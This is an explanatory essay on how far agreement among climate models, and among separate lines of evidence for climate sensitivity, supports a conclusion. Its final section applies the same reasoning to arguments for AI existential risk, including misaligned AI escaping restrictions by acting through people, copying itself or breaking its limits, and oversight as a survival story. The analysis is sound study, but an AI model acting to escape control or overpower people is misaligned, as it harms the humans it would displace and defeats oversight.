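A likelihood ratio shows how much these results might shift someone's opinion. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the models share a serious error, and that the observed trend would be 30 percent likely if they do. If they don't, the probability of the observed trend is about 4 percent, judging by the 20 of 495 runs that matched it. The likelihood ratio is then about 7.5, and the probability of a shared error rises to about 65 percent. The 4 percent figure depends on the models having the right amount of natural variation and on using the lowest observational estimate.

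If there is a shared error, scientists disagree about what it is. Kang, Putrasahan and colleagues (2026), in *Km-scale coupled simulation and model–observation SST trend discrepancy*, suspect ocean eddies, swirling currents that are too small for most GCMs to simulate. Their model has cells 5 kilometres wide in the ocean and 10 in the atmosphere, so it computes these eddies and deep storm clouds directly instead of using parameterizations. It reproduced the cooling of both the southeastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean between 1979 and 2014. Fewer than ten of 714 conventional runs matched both trends as they appear in two of the observational datasets.

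In this simulation, stronger winds over the Southern Ocean change the currents there, and eddies carry less heat towards Antarctica. The currents take the heat eastward into other oceans, and the Pacific part of the Southern Ocean cools. Winds spread the cooling towards the equator and increase evaporation, which cools the water further. Off Peru and Chile, the cooler water favours low cloud, which reflects sunlight and adds to the cooling. This cloud response is too weak in most GCMs, so they might miss the tropical cooling even if they simulated the Southern Ocean correctly.

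However, Kang and colleagues had only one run of this model, and one run can match observations by chance. Their model also has faults, including an equatorial Pacific that is too cold. They mention an analysis of seven other high-resolution models in which finer grids did not consistently help, though some of those grids may still have been too coarse to resolve the eddies.

Lin and Watanabe (2026), in *North Atlantic influence reconciling model-observation discrepancy in the tropical Pacific warming pattern*, trace part of the discrepancy to the North Atlantic, which alternates between warmer and cooler periods that last for decades. In the observations, a warm North Atlantic goes with a stronger temperature contrast across the Pacific. The models reproduce the timing of the Atlantic changes but get their effect on the Pacific wrong. When Lin and Watanabe replaced the simulated effect with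 the observed one, the models' average trend in the contrast rose from −0.05 to 0.29°C per 44 years, closing about two-thirds of the gap with the observed trend of 0.47°C.

Some of that improvement was guaranteed, because the replacement pattern came from observations. The improvement helps locate the error but doesn't explain it. In 50 runs of one model, correcting the Atlantic effect and a second suspected error raised the estimated chance of reaching the observed trend from practically zero to 14 percent. Even with both corrections, the observed trend would have been unusual, and they attribute part of it to a natural swing in the Pacific.

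There are other possible explanations for the mismatch. US CLIVAR's *Why tropical Pacific subsurface cooling doesn't surface in climate models* describes research into why subsurface cooling does not reach the ocean surface in simulations. *Heating the land cools the eastern and equatorial Pacific* (2026) suggests that models may underestimate how much faster land warms than sea. *Present-day tropical precipitation and cloud feedbacks determine future equatorial Pacific trends* (2026) finds that errors in cloud feedbacks probably make models predict too little extra warming in the east. Correcting those errors alone would make the mismatch worse, so the paper suggests that models also lack some other process, perhaps small-scale ocean motion.

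It therefore seems more likely than not that the models share some error, although no specific error has been established. Most of the proposed errors involve the ocean or clouds, where GCMs rely on parameterizations or on grids that are too coarse. Parker warned about this situation, in which models agree because they leave out the same thing. The strong El Niño described in Carbon Brief's *State of the climate* (2026) will not settle whether the models share an error, because an El Niño warms the eastern Pacific only temporarily.

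### The Department of Energy's review

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, which used mismatches of this kind to argue against mainstream climate science. Its five authors, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Roy Spencer and Ross McKitrick, were all established critics of mainstream conclusions. They argued that models whose sensitivities range from 1.8 to 5.7°C offer little guidance on how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. They also argued that models generally "run hot", simulating too much recent surface warming and too much amplification in the troposphere, and therefore exaggerate future warming.

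The argument dates back to at least 2006, when 66 scientists told Canada's prime minister in a letter that observations did not support the models, leaving "little reason to trust model predictions of the future". Lloyd, who quotes the letter, replied that support for a model is a matter of degree and depends on what people use the model for.

More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, answered the 2025 review with a long joint critique, accusing it of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting research. Hausfather made a similar complaint about the review's use of his own paper. The review used a figure from the paper's supplement to show that old projections overestimated carbon dioxide concentrations. The projections mostly did, but the review left out the paper's main finding, that the models predicted the warming well.

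The review was right that some of these errors exist. Kang and colleagues say that conventional models overestimate recent global warming because they miss the cooling in the Pacific and the Southern Ocean, and Simpson and colleagues accept that most models warm the tropical troposphere too much. These errors are good reasons to distrust a projection taken straight from the model average, but much weaker reasons to doubt that greenhouse gases cause substantial warming, which the older projections predicted correctly.

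It is also unclear whether correcting the Pacific error would lower projections of future warming. If the cooling in the east is a natural swing, it has temporarily hidden some of the warming from greenhouse gases, and marking models down for warming faster than the recent record may penalize some of the better ones. *Accounting for Pacific climate variability* found higher projected warming when it allowed for this. If the cooling is instead a lasting response to greenhouse gases, the implications are different, so the review's conclusion depends on a question scientists have not settled.

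### Whether simple physics explains which claims succeeded

Simpson and colleagues' review covers 27 comparisons between modelled and observed trends.

| Grade | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Success: most models get the direction and size right | 10 | Global temperature, total water vapour in the air, marine heatwaves |
| Partial success: right direction, doubtful size or reasons | 7 | Tropical troposphere, Arctic sea ice, contrast between wet and dry tropical regions |
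| Discrepancy | 6 | Tropical Pacific pattern, Southern Ocean temperature, winter winds over the North Atlantic |
| Uncertain | 4 | Winter temperatures in central Eurasia, storms in the Southern Hemisphere |

Claims have generally matched observations better when they have a short physical explanation, such as that greenhouse gases trap heat, that warmer air holds more vapour, or that condensing vapour warms the air above the tropics. Claims about global averages have also done well. Most of the discrepancies involve regional winds or ocean patterns, which depend on many interacting processes, several of them parameterized.

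There are exceptions on both sides. Models correctly simulated a weakening of the summer jet stream over Eurasia, although winds are usually a weak point. They failed on humidity near the ground in dry regions, which might seem a matter of simple physics. The models' humidity there rose almost as fast as the air's capacity to hold vapour, while the observed humidity did not rise on average. Warmer air can hold more vapour, but a dry region may not have the water to supply it, so even a simple physical explanation depends on the assumption that nothing else interferes.

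The pattern also depends on how scientists chose the cases. Simpson and colleagues warn that a discrepancy is probably easier to publish than a success, and that someone who checks enough variables, regions and periods will find a mismatch by chance. If researchers checked 25 unrelated trends, they should expect about one to fall in the most extreme 4 percent of a perfect model's runs. The chance of such a mismatch weakens the case against the models in the Pacific if the right figure is 20 matches in 495, but much less if it is one in 495.

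The comparison could also be biased in the models' favour. Scientists have traced several apparent model failures to problems in the observations, including a supposed increase in cold extremes in northern winters that came from changes in where people took measurements. Even if these corrections are all right, researchers have more reason to look for faults in data that contradict the models than in data that agree with them, so some apparent successes may rest on faulty data that no one has caught.

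Hausfather and colleagues reduced selection bias by searching for every early projection that met set criteria. But their study covers only global temperature, which is among the easiest quantities to predict. None of these comparisons measures how much agreement itself adds to a claim's reliability. To measure that, someone would have to collect past claims on which the models agreed and others on which they disagreed, then check whether the agreed claims came true more often than the typical model's predictions did where the models disagreed.

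## How much of the support comes from evidence other than climate models

One way to judge how much agreement among models adds to a claim is to set the agreement aside and see how much support remains, since past predictions do not show this. The claim that added carbon dioxide warms the surface keeps most of its support, because its main evidence is physics that scientists can test without a GCM. The claim that people caused most of the recent warming depends more on models.

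### Evidence for the core claims

Physicists can calculate the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, F, from laboratory spectroscopy, which measures the wavelengths that a gas absorbs. They enter these measurements into a line-by-line code, a program that calculates absorption at each wavelength separately. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) reports that such codes agree closely and puts the immediate effect of a doubling at 2.9 watts per square metre. The stratosphere then cools within a few months, which adds 0.9. Rapid changes in clouds, water vapour and the land surface add another 0.2, for a total of 4.0.

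A line-by-line code is a model too, but observations have verified it, and errors in the spectroscopic data contribute less than 1 percent to the uncertainty. GCMs are needed mainly for the last 0.2 of F, which would still be about 3.8 without them.

Satellites measure the radiation that leaves the planet. In 2001 John Harries and colleagues compared satellite spectra from 1970 and 1997 and found that less heat was escaping at wavelengths that carbon dioxide and methane absorb. Newer instruments track how the total outgoing radiation varies from year to year as the surface warms and cools. These variations may differ from the response to a century of warming, so researchers use climate models to check how well the short-term variations indicate the long-term response.

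*Computer models and the evidence of anthropogenic climate change* (Vezér, 2016) lists evidence of warming besides thermometer readings from weather stations: rising ocean heat, sea level and humidity, and shrinking glaciers, spring snow cover and Arctic sea ice. It would be very surprising to find all of these if the surface had not warmed. They do not show what caused the warming, however, because a brighter sun could also melt glaciers.

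Scientists predicted the warming before GCMs existed. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass wrote that if carbon dioxide and temperature both rose for the rest of the century, this would firmly establish carbon dioxide as an important cause of climate change. Both did rise, but this didn't establish the cause as firmly as Plass claimed, because something else could have warmed the planet over the same period. Still, the success of his prediction did not depend on agreement among GCMs.

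Ancient climates provide a further check. During the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the planet was 3 to 7°C colder than in the centuries before industrialization, and air trapped in ice cores shows that the atmosphere held less carbon dioxide. About 3 million years ago, in the middle of the Pliocene, the planet was 1 to 5°C warmer than in those centuries, and the atmosphere held more carbon dioxide. Scientists infer these temperatures from proxies, such as the chemistry of old sediments, and need a model of how each proxy responds to temperature.

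Sherwood and colleagues conclude that no estimate of climate sensitivity is purely observational. But a model of how a shell records temperature has little in common with a global climate model's formula for clouds, so the two are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

### Three lines of evidence for climate sensitivity

Sherwood and colleagues estimated climate sensitivity from three lines of evidence: the physical processes involved, the warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates. They estimated a measure closely related to equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), based on the first 150 years after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide. In long model runs, ECS is on average about 6 percent higher than this measure.

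For the process evidence, they assessed each part of λ, the extra heat that the planet sheds per degree of warming. If only temperature changed, λ would be 3.20 watts per square metre. Water vapour, together with changes in how temperature falls with height, lowers it by 1.15, melting ice and snow by 0.30, and clouds by 0.45. So

λ = 3.20 − 1.15 − 0.30 − 0.45 = 1.30,

and the sensitivity is 4.0/1.30, or about 3.1°C. The uncertainty in λ is 0.44, and clouds account for more than half of its variance.

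They estimated the cloud figure by assessing six cloud responses separately, rather than simply taking it from GCMs. They used satellite observations, theory and small-scale models with cells about 10 to 100 metres wide, which simulate the air motions that form clouds. These small-scale models partly depend on GCMs, which are used to set how the surrounding air changes as the planet warms.

The historical evidence compares the warming with the heating that caused it. Let ΔF be the increase in heating, ΔT the warming, and ΔN the energy imbalance, the part of the heating that the planet has not yet balanced by sending more heat to space. Then

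λ = (ΔF − ΔN)/ΔT.

With round numbers of 2.4 for ΔF, 0.8 for ΔN and 1.0°C for ΔT, λ is 1.6 and the sensitivity is 4.0/1.6, or 2.5°C.

This figure needs a correction because how much heat the planet loses depends on where the ocean warms. Recent warming has been strong in the western tropical Pacific, which favours clouds that cool the planet. If the warming evens out later, as GCMs predict, the planet will shed less heat per degree of warming. Sherwood and colleagues used six GCM experiments to estimate the correction at about 0.5. In the example, that lowers λ to 1.1 and raises the sensitivity to about 3.6°C, so the historical estimate depends heavily on GCMs even though it starts from measurements.

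Ancient climates had thousands of years to adjust, so their imbalance is close to zero and λ is roughly ΔF/ΔT. If the ice age was 5°C colder and the heating was 8 watts per square metre lower, λ was 1.6 and the sensitivity was 2.5°C. If the ice age was 7°C colder and the heating was lower by the same amount, the sensitivity was 3.5°C. Sherwood and colleagues found a most likely value of about 2.5°C from cold periods and 3.2°C from warm ones.

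They combined the evidence by calculating how probable each line of evidence would be at every possible climate sensitivity, then multiplying those probabilities. They illustrate the method with a thermometer that typically errs by 2°C. If a second thermometer of a different type is equally accurate and gives the same reading, the typical error falls to 1.4°C. Using the first thermometer again would not reduce the error.

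A simplified calculation with two of the lines shows the effect. The process evidence gives a λ of 1.30 with a typical error of 0.44, and the corrected historical evidence gives about 1.07 with a typical error of 0.55. Multiplying the likelihoods amounts to weighting each estimate by one over its squared error:

λ = (1.30/0.44² + 1.07/0.55²) / (1/0.44² + 1/0.55²) ≈ 1.21.

The typical error falls to 0.34, which is smaller than either line's own error.

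With all three lines of evidence, they found a 66 percent chance that the sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C, and a 90 percent chance that it lies between 2.3 and 4.7°C. The historical warming did most to rule out low values, and the ice age did most to rule out high ones. The ranges from the three lines only had to overlap. For example, if one line showed that the sensitivity was above 3°C and another that it was between 0 and 4°C, together they would place it between 3 and 4°C.

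The result also depends on the prior, the probabilities assigned before considering the evidence. Assigning equal probability to every sensitivity up to 20°C, instead of to every strength of each feedback, moved the 66 percent range to 2.8–4.5°C.

### Whether the three lines share errors

Multiplying the likelihoods from different lines of evidence is justified only if their errors are independent, so Sherwood and colleagues looked for errors that could affect more than one line. They set aside errors that would push two lines in opposite directions, since ignoring them could only overstate the uncertainty. For instance, a mistake about how clouds respond to the pattern of ocean warming would probably make the historical estimate too high and the estimate from ancient climates too low.

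The most serious shared error they found involves the tropical Pacific. If the growing temperature contrast between the ocean's west and east is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, GCMs lack a process that limits warming. The process estimate would then be too high, and so would the historical one, because its correction assumes that the contrast is temporary.

They tested this by giving the two estimates a common error of 0.21 in λ. The 90 percent range from these two lines of evidence widened only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. An error of that size implies a correlation of about 0.18, so by the formula for the effective number of models, the two are equivalent to roughly 1.7 independent lines of evidence. However, the test assumes that the shared error is modest, and the cause of the Pacific pattern is still unsettled despite observations since 2020.

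A harsher test is to discard a whole line of evidence. The table shows the results in degrees Celsius.

| Evidence used | Median | 66 percent range | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines | 3.1 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without process evidence | 3.1 | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without historical warming | 2.9 | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without ancient climates | 3.3 | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |

The lower end of the 90 percent range never falls below 2°C, so the conclusion that doubling carbon dioxide causes substantial warming does not depend on any one line of evidence. The upper end is less secure. It rises to 6.4°C without the evidence from ancient climates, and to 6.9°C without the process evidence if every sensitivity is also assigned equal probability at the start.

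Sherwood and colleagues left out some evidence that might not be independent of the rest. They excluded evidence from a warm period about 56 million years ago, partly because its proxies probably share errors with those for the Pliocene. They also excluded emergent constraints, which use a relationship found across GCMs between something measurable today and future warming, because they were unsure how independent these were of the other evidence.

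### How the IPCC treated high-sensitivity models

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) drew heavily on this assessment in its 2021 report, though it also considered emergent constraints. Its best estimate for ECS was 3°C, with a very likely range of 2–5°C. It narrowed the likely range from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

GCMs did not converge in the same way, and their climate sensitivities spanned a wider range in CMIP6 (1.8 to 5.6°C) than in CMIP5. *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* (2024) attributes the IPCC's narrower range to combining several lines of evidence. If the IPCC had averaged the models instead, its central estimate would have risen to nearly 4°C.

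The panel gave less weight to models with very high sensitivities because many of them simulated too much warming in recent decades, and some also simulated ancient climates badly. Its main temperature projections combined GCM results, adjusted for how well the models matched past warming, with results from a simple model that used the assessed range of ECS. It still described the hottest models' outcomes as unlikely but dangerous.

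The panel had reasons for its weights other than how many models agreed. But recent warming helped both to set the range of ECS and to mark down the hot models, so the two methods agree partly because they rely on the same temperature record. A natural swing in the Pacific that held back recent warming would mislead both.

### Current disputes about the estimate

James Hansen and colleagues argue for a much higher sensitivity. *Climate sensitivity, sea level and atmospheric carbon dioxide* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 2013) had estimated 3°C, give or take 1°C, from the ice ages, and warned that the temperature of the last ice age was poorly known. In 2023 Hansen and other colleagues raised the estimate to 4.8°C, largely because newer evidence suggested that the last ice age had been colder than previously thought. In 2025 they put it at about 4.5°C and argued that aerosols had offset more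 of the greenhouse warming than the IPCC thought.

Aerosols have a large effect on λ. If they offset an extra 0.5 watts per square metre, the ΔF of 2.4 in the historical example becomes 1.9, λ falls from 1.6 to 1.1, and the sensitivity rises from 2.5 to 3.6°C. Correcting for the Pacific pattern as well would lower λ to 0.6 and raise the sensitivity to 6.7°C. The historical record alone therefore cannot rule out Hansen's figure. The ice age is stronger evidence against it, but only if the ice age was warmer than Hansen thinks.

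When Sherwood and colleagues estimated climate sensitivity from the ice age, they lacked reliable reconstructions of the geographical pattern of the cooling, so they did not allow for it. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, found that including this pattern lowers the estimate.

Satellites have tracked the energy imbalance since about 2000, and it has grown quickly. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues found that GCMs with low sensitivities, especially those below 2.5°C, did not reproduce this growth. Their result counts against the low end of the range, but it does not establish a value as high as Hansen's.

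Evidence from clouds has instead lowered the estimate. For a given amount of water, a cloud with more ice reflects less sunlight, so clouds brighten as warming turns their ice to liquid. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026) found in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* that GCMs contain less cloud ice than satellite observations show, and therefore underestimate this brightening. Correcting the underestimate lowered the likely range of ECS from 2.6–4.0°C to 2.5–3.7°C, and the median from 3.2 to 3.0°C.

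Their correction relies on a relationship across only eight CMIP6 models. The correlation is strong (−0.93), and it held when they left out each model in turn. But models developed from the same earlier models can fit closely for reasons that do not hold in the real atmosphere, and eight is a small sample even if none of them are related.

These disputes affect how quickly the world would have to cut emissions to stay below a given temperature. They do not cast doubt on the claim that added carbon dioxide warms the surface. Hansen's estimate and the one by Zhou and colleagues differ by about 1.5°C, but both imply considerable warming.

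### Whether varied evidence makes attribution stronger and more secure

Comparisons of model runs with and without human influences can rule out other causes of warming, which Plass's prediction did not do. Vezér defends the conclusion, drawn from such comparisons, that human activity caused more than half of the warming between 1951 and 2010. He argues that varied evidence strengthens this conclusion, because the different findings would be unlikely to agree if it were false. The variety also makes the conclusion more secure in Staley's sense, because other evidence can still support it if one line fails.

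Vezér's examples use different methods. Gareth Jones and colleagues compared surface temperatures with eight GCMs, while Markus Huber and Reto Knutti used a simpler model based on the planet's energy balance. Tim Barnett and colleagues found a pattern of ocean warming that two GCMs reproduced when they included human influences, but that natural causes could not explain. Jan Laštovička and colleagues found that the upper atmosphere had cooled and contracted, as greenhouse theory predicts.

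The cooling of the upper atmosphere is especially useful evidence because it helps rule out a brighter sun as the cause of the warming. Vezér accepts that agreement provides little support until scientists have considered what else could have produced it, including solar changes, volcanoes and natural variability.

Vezér also answers Parker's objection that if each model result is only weak evidence, a second result can secure only the claim that there is weak evidence. He replies that many independent results would be unlikely to point the same way, even weakly, if the conclusion were false. For a group of similar GCMs, this reply depends on the independence that Parker doubts. It works better for Vezér's whole body of evidence, because a mistake in a cloud formula cannot change a satellite's measured orbit or the temperature of seawater.

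Attribution still depends on models more than the basic greenhouse claim does. Scientists cannot observe an Earth without industry, so they have to calculate how its temperature would have changed. If GCMs greatly underestimated slow natural swings in temperature, several of Vezér's studies would be wrong at once. The cooling of the upper atmosphere would still be evidence that greenhouse gases are affecting the climate, but it would not show that they caused more than half of the surface warming.

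### How to count and combine lines of evidence

In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga questions how much support varied evidence can give a hypothesis. He argues that scientists have no accepted way to decide when two methods are different enough to count as separate evidence. Different kinds of evidence also tend to conflict, or concern such different things that it is unclear whether they bear on the same hypothesis, and scientists have no general method for combining them.

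His example is the spread of influenza. Doctors who had watched outbreaks believed it passed through close contact, while mathematical models and some animal experiments suggested it could travel through the air. Health officials had to decide whether hospital staff needed surgical masks or expensive filtering ones. British guidance in 2007 cited the "balance of evidence" without explaining how anyone had weighed it.

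Sherwood and colleagues did explain how they weighed the evidence. They converted every piece of it into a likelihood for λ or the sensitivity, so that cloud measurements could be compared with ice cores. Their method also makes the number of lines of evidence less important. The ice age and the Pliocene can count as one line or two, provided that the calculation includes the errors they share.

But the conversion takes judgement, as Stegenga would expect. Simple calculations from the historical record used to give lower estimates of climate sensitivity than other evidence did, and much of that conflict disappeared when GCMs showed that the pattern of ocean warming mattered. The correction has a physical explanation, so it isn't just a way to make the lines of evidence agree, but part of their present agreement depends on it.

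*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon 2017) distinguishes two kinds of independence. Methods are ontically independent if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. Results are probabilistically independent if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result doesn't change the probability of the other. Only probabilistic independence guarantees that two results which each support a hypothesis support it more strongly together than either does alone.

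They give the example of a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla, a district of San Diego. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60 percent are blond and 60 percent have type A blood. For the other suspects, both figures are 40 percent. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 percent. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 percent of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33 percent. This happens even though the hair and blood tests are unrelated, because hair color and blood type are not independent among the suspects.

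Climate evidence can be dependent in the same way. Ship thermometers and satellites that measure clouds are different instruments, but the pattern of warming in the Pacific influences what both record.

Shared methods are a more familiar problem. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues used six kinds of test to argue that genes are made of DNA. Critics pointed out that every test used the same purified material, which might have contained traces of protein. Avery's group was right about DNA, but the six tests gave less support than their number suggested. Zhou and colleagues obtained a lower sensitivity from three satellite datasets, but used the same eight GCMs to interpret all three. The agreement gives some protection against a fault in one dataset, but not against a fault in the relationship the GCMs give between the satellite data and sensitivity.

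Stegenga and Menon add that two lines of evidence can share a theory without harm if the theory is practically certain, such as the physics of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. A shared assumption about how the Pacific will warm is more worrying, because scientists are much less sure about that.

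## Arguments for AI risk and the assumptions they share

People who worry about advanced AI have offered many arguments that it could cause a catastrophe. Agreement among these arguments can look like agreement among climate models. As with the models, the arguments may support one another, or they may rely on the same few assumptions, which could all be wrong.

People have compared the two subjects before. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI unit, called in 2023 for an AI body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But a brief search found no author who has applied the philosophers' tests for climate models to arguments about AI risk, so the comparison has to be built step by step.

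### What would correspond to a climate model

Arguments for AI risk cannot meet Lloyd's condition that observations support the shared result, because the catastrophe they describe has not happened. Under Lehtinen's more modest rule, which still applies, a conclusion does not depend on an assumption if people can reach the conclusion without it.

A climate modeller can also run a model to find out what its assumptions imply, whereas most arguments about AI risk are verbal. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson asked what a formal model would need in order to test one of these arguments in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024). Its conclusion is that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Its premises are that people cannot specify their values perfectly, that a system with a badly specified goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources, that enough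 of this would kill everyone, and that restrictions will not contain a sufficiently powerful system. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the conclusion is true.

A crude model can still be useful, but a model of a rocket's flight cannot show whether the rocket will miss the Moon if it leaves out the Moon's motion. Similarly, a model with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" could not test the AI argument, because it assumes away the difficulty of specifying what people value. A useful model would have to let the system dismantle almost anything, including its own restrictions, and include outcomes that represent extinction. For a rigorous result, experts would also have to be able to work out the system's best strategies. Each requirement makes the model more complicated, and Kovarik and colleagues suspect that current methods may not be adequate. AI risk therefore has no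 counterpart to the energy balance model, which provides a simple check on GCM results about warming.

Their example also shows that variety does little for an argument when it supports only one step. They list four ways in which a system might get around its restrictions: by acting through people or organisations, by building tools or copies of itself, by breaking the restrictions, or by doing something its designers did not foresee. Only one of these has to work, but the other three premises have no such alternatives. If each of those premises independently has a 70 percent chance of being true, the whole argument has at most a 0.7³, or about 34 percent, chance of holding, however many ways around the restrictions are added.

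### The premises behind the arguments

The June 2024 version of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* contains eleven arguments that AI could cause human extinction or drastically limit human influence over the long-run future. A later version has ten, including only one argument about catastrophic tools and a new argument from expert opinion.

Four of the eleven arguments are about losing control to AI. Capable systems might pursue bad goals or displace humans as humans displaced other animals. People might hand over decisions to systems that decide better than they do, or events might move too fast for people to respond. Three arguments are about destructive technology, which could empower small groups, let someone carry out a terrible project with few helpers, or cause accidents. Two are about what people do to one another, either by using AI to pursue a future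 that others would find catastrophic or by competing in ways that harm everyone. The last two are that very large changes bring large risks and that systems nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences, and neither describes a particular disaster.

The list's compilers warn that the arguments often do not describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. In the online discussion of the later version, one participant objected to asking readers for each argument's likelihood ratio, because the ratios are not conditionally independent. A reader who multiplied them would count the same consideration several times, as a scientist would by multiplying the likelihood ratios of ten copies of one GCM.

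The table reconstructs the assumptions that four arguments for AI risk depend on. The first three columns follow AI Impacts' premises and add some unstated ones. The last column covers an argument that AI could gradually weaken society's ability to recover from shocks.

| Premise | Misaligned agents | Misuse | Competitive pressure | Gradual loss of resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes much more powerful or much more widely used | Yes, enough to overpower people | Yes, enough to help make weapons of mass destruction | Yes, enough to intensify competition | Yes, though wide use may be enough |
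| AI systems pursue goals of their own | Yes | No | No | No |
| Those goals conflict seriously with human interests | Yes | No | No | No |
| Some people want a catastrophe or would risk one | No | Yes | No | No |
| Competition leads people to accept dangers they would rather avoid | No, but it would add to the risk | No | Yes | No, but it would add to the risk |
| People and institutions fail to prevent or repair the damage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

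All four arguments assume that AI will become more powerful or more widespread, and that human defences will fail. Only the argument about misaligned agents also relies on premises about AI's goals, so someone who rejects those premises still has to answer the other three. Someone confident that societies will notice and fix serious problems in time has a reply to all four.

The shared premises also differ more than they appear to in the table. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the misuse argument assumes much less about AI's abilities than the misalignment argument does. They cite researchers who used a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Arguments about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, usually assume systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks. Evidence that AI will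 never reach that level would greatly weaken the misalignment argument but leave much of the misuse argument intact.

The arguments made in public debate are less varied than a list suggests. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman interview podcast. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. The leading pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans, appeared in 14 arguments by 12 speakers. Because these speakers repeat the same story, they don't each provide an independent reason to believe it. One podcast is a narrow sample, though, and its guests may repeat one another more than researchers do in print.

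### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Some writers divide existential risks from AI into decisive ones, which strike all at once, and accumulative ones, which build up over time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists as accumulative risks the erosion of shared knowledge, the concentration of power, mass unemployment, the lock-in of one set of values, and growing dependence on machines. Together, these could leave a society unable to survive a shock it would once have recovered from, even if none of them is fatal on its own.

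The distinction does not match the one between misalignment and other risks. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who have worked on estimating AI risk, point out that AI systems might slowly accumulate power and then destroy humanity all at once.

The gradual argument adds the most variety to the list because it requires neither superhuman AI nor hostile goals. By Lehtinen's rule, this shows that the conclusion "AI could cause a catastrophe" does not depend on either. But the argument has premises of its own: that the separate harms make one another worse, and that people fail to correct them over decades. Its practical advantage is that researchers could watch for many of the harms as they develop, whereas a sudden takeover might give no warning.

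### Agreement, addition and estimation

"There are many arguments for AI risk" can mean three things, and only two of them resemble agreement among climate models.

It can mean that several arguments support one claim. Suppose ten arguments all conclude that a powerful AI system would escape human control. Each argument needs two premises, each premise has a 50 percent chance of being true, and a single sound argument is enough. If the premises are all different and independent, each argument has a 25 percent chance of being sound, and the probability that at least one is sound is

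1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94 percent.

If all ten arguments share one of their premises, the probability is

0.5 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 50 percent.

If all the arguments for AI risk share a premise, the probability that at least one of them is sound cannot exceed the probability of that premise, however many arguments there are. Similarly, an error shared by climate models limits how much support their agreement provides. The probability that at least one argument is sound is a minimum for the probability of the conclusion, because the conclusion can be true even if every argument for it is bad.

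It can also mean that there are several routes to catastrophe. Suppose someone gives misaligned AI a 3 percent chance of destroying humanity, misuse 2 percent and a war over AI 1 percent. If at most one of these can happen, the total risk is 6 percent. Each route adds to the total, but the chance of one, such as misuse, is no reason to believe in another, such as misalignment.

Shared premises do not spoil this addition, but they make the total fragile. If all three routes require much more powerful AI, and there is a 50 percent chance that anyone will build it, the total is 12 percent if they do and zero if they don't. Double counting is a worse problem. For any two routes A and B,

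P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

and the last term can be large. "Capable systems will pursue bad goals" and "AI will displace us as we displaced other animals" may be two descriptions of the same event. Anyone who adds up a probability for each of AI Impacts' eleven arguments will get a total that is too high.

Finally, agreement can mean that several methods give similar estimates of one probability. Climate scientists estimate climate sensitivity in a similar way, using physical processes, historical warming and ancient climates. Such agreement could support the estimate if the methods do not rely on the same inputs.

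### Survival stories and estimates from opposite ends

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from what would have to be true for humanity to survive, whereas most estimates of AI risk start from what would have to be true for AI to destroy humanity. It describes four survival stories. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans it. In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity.

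Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of each story's probability of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table gives five of the paper's illustrations.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
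| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist puts the chance of destruction 6,561 times as high as the strong optimist does, although their probabilities for each story differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5 percent. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 percent must still give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 percent to keep the risk at or below 5 percent, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

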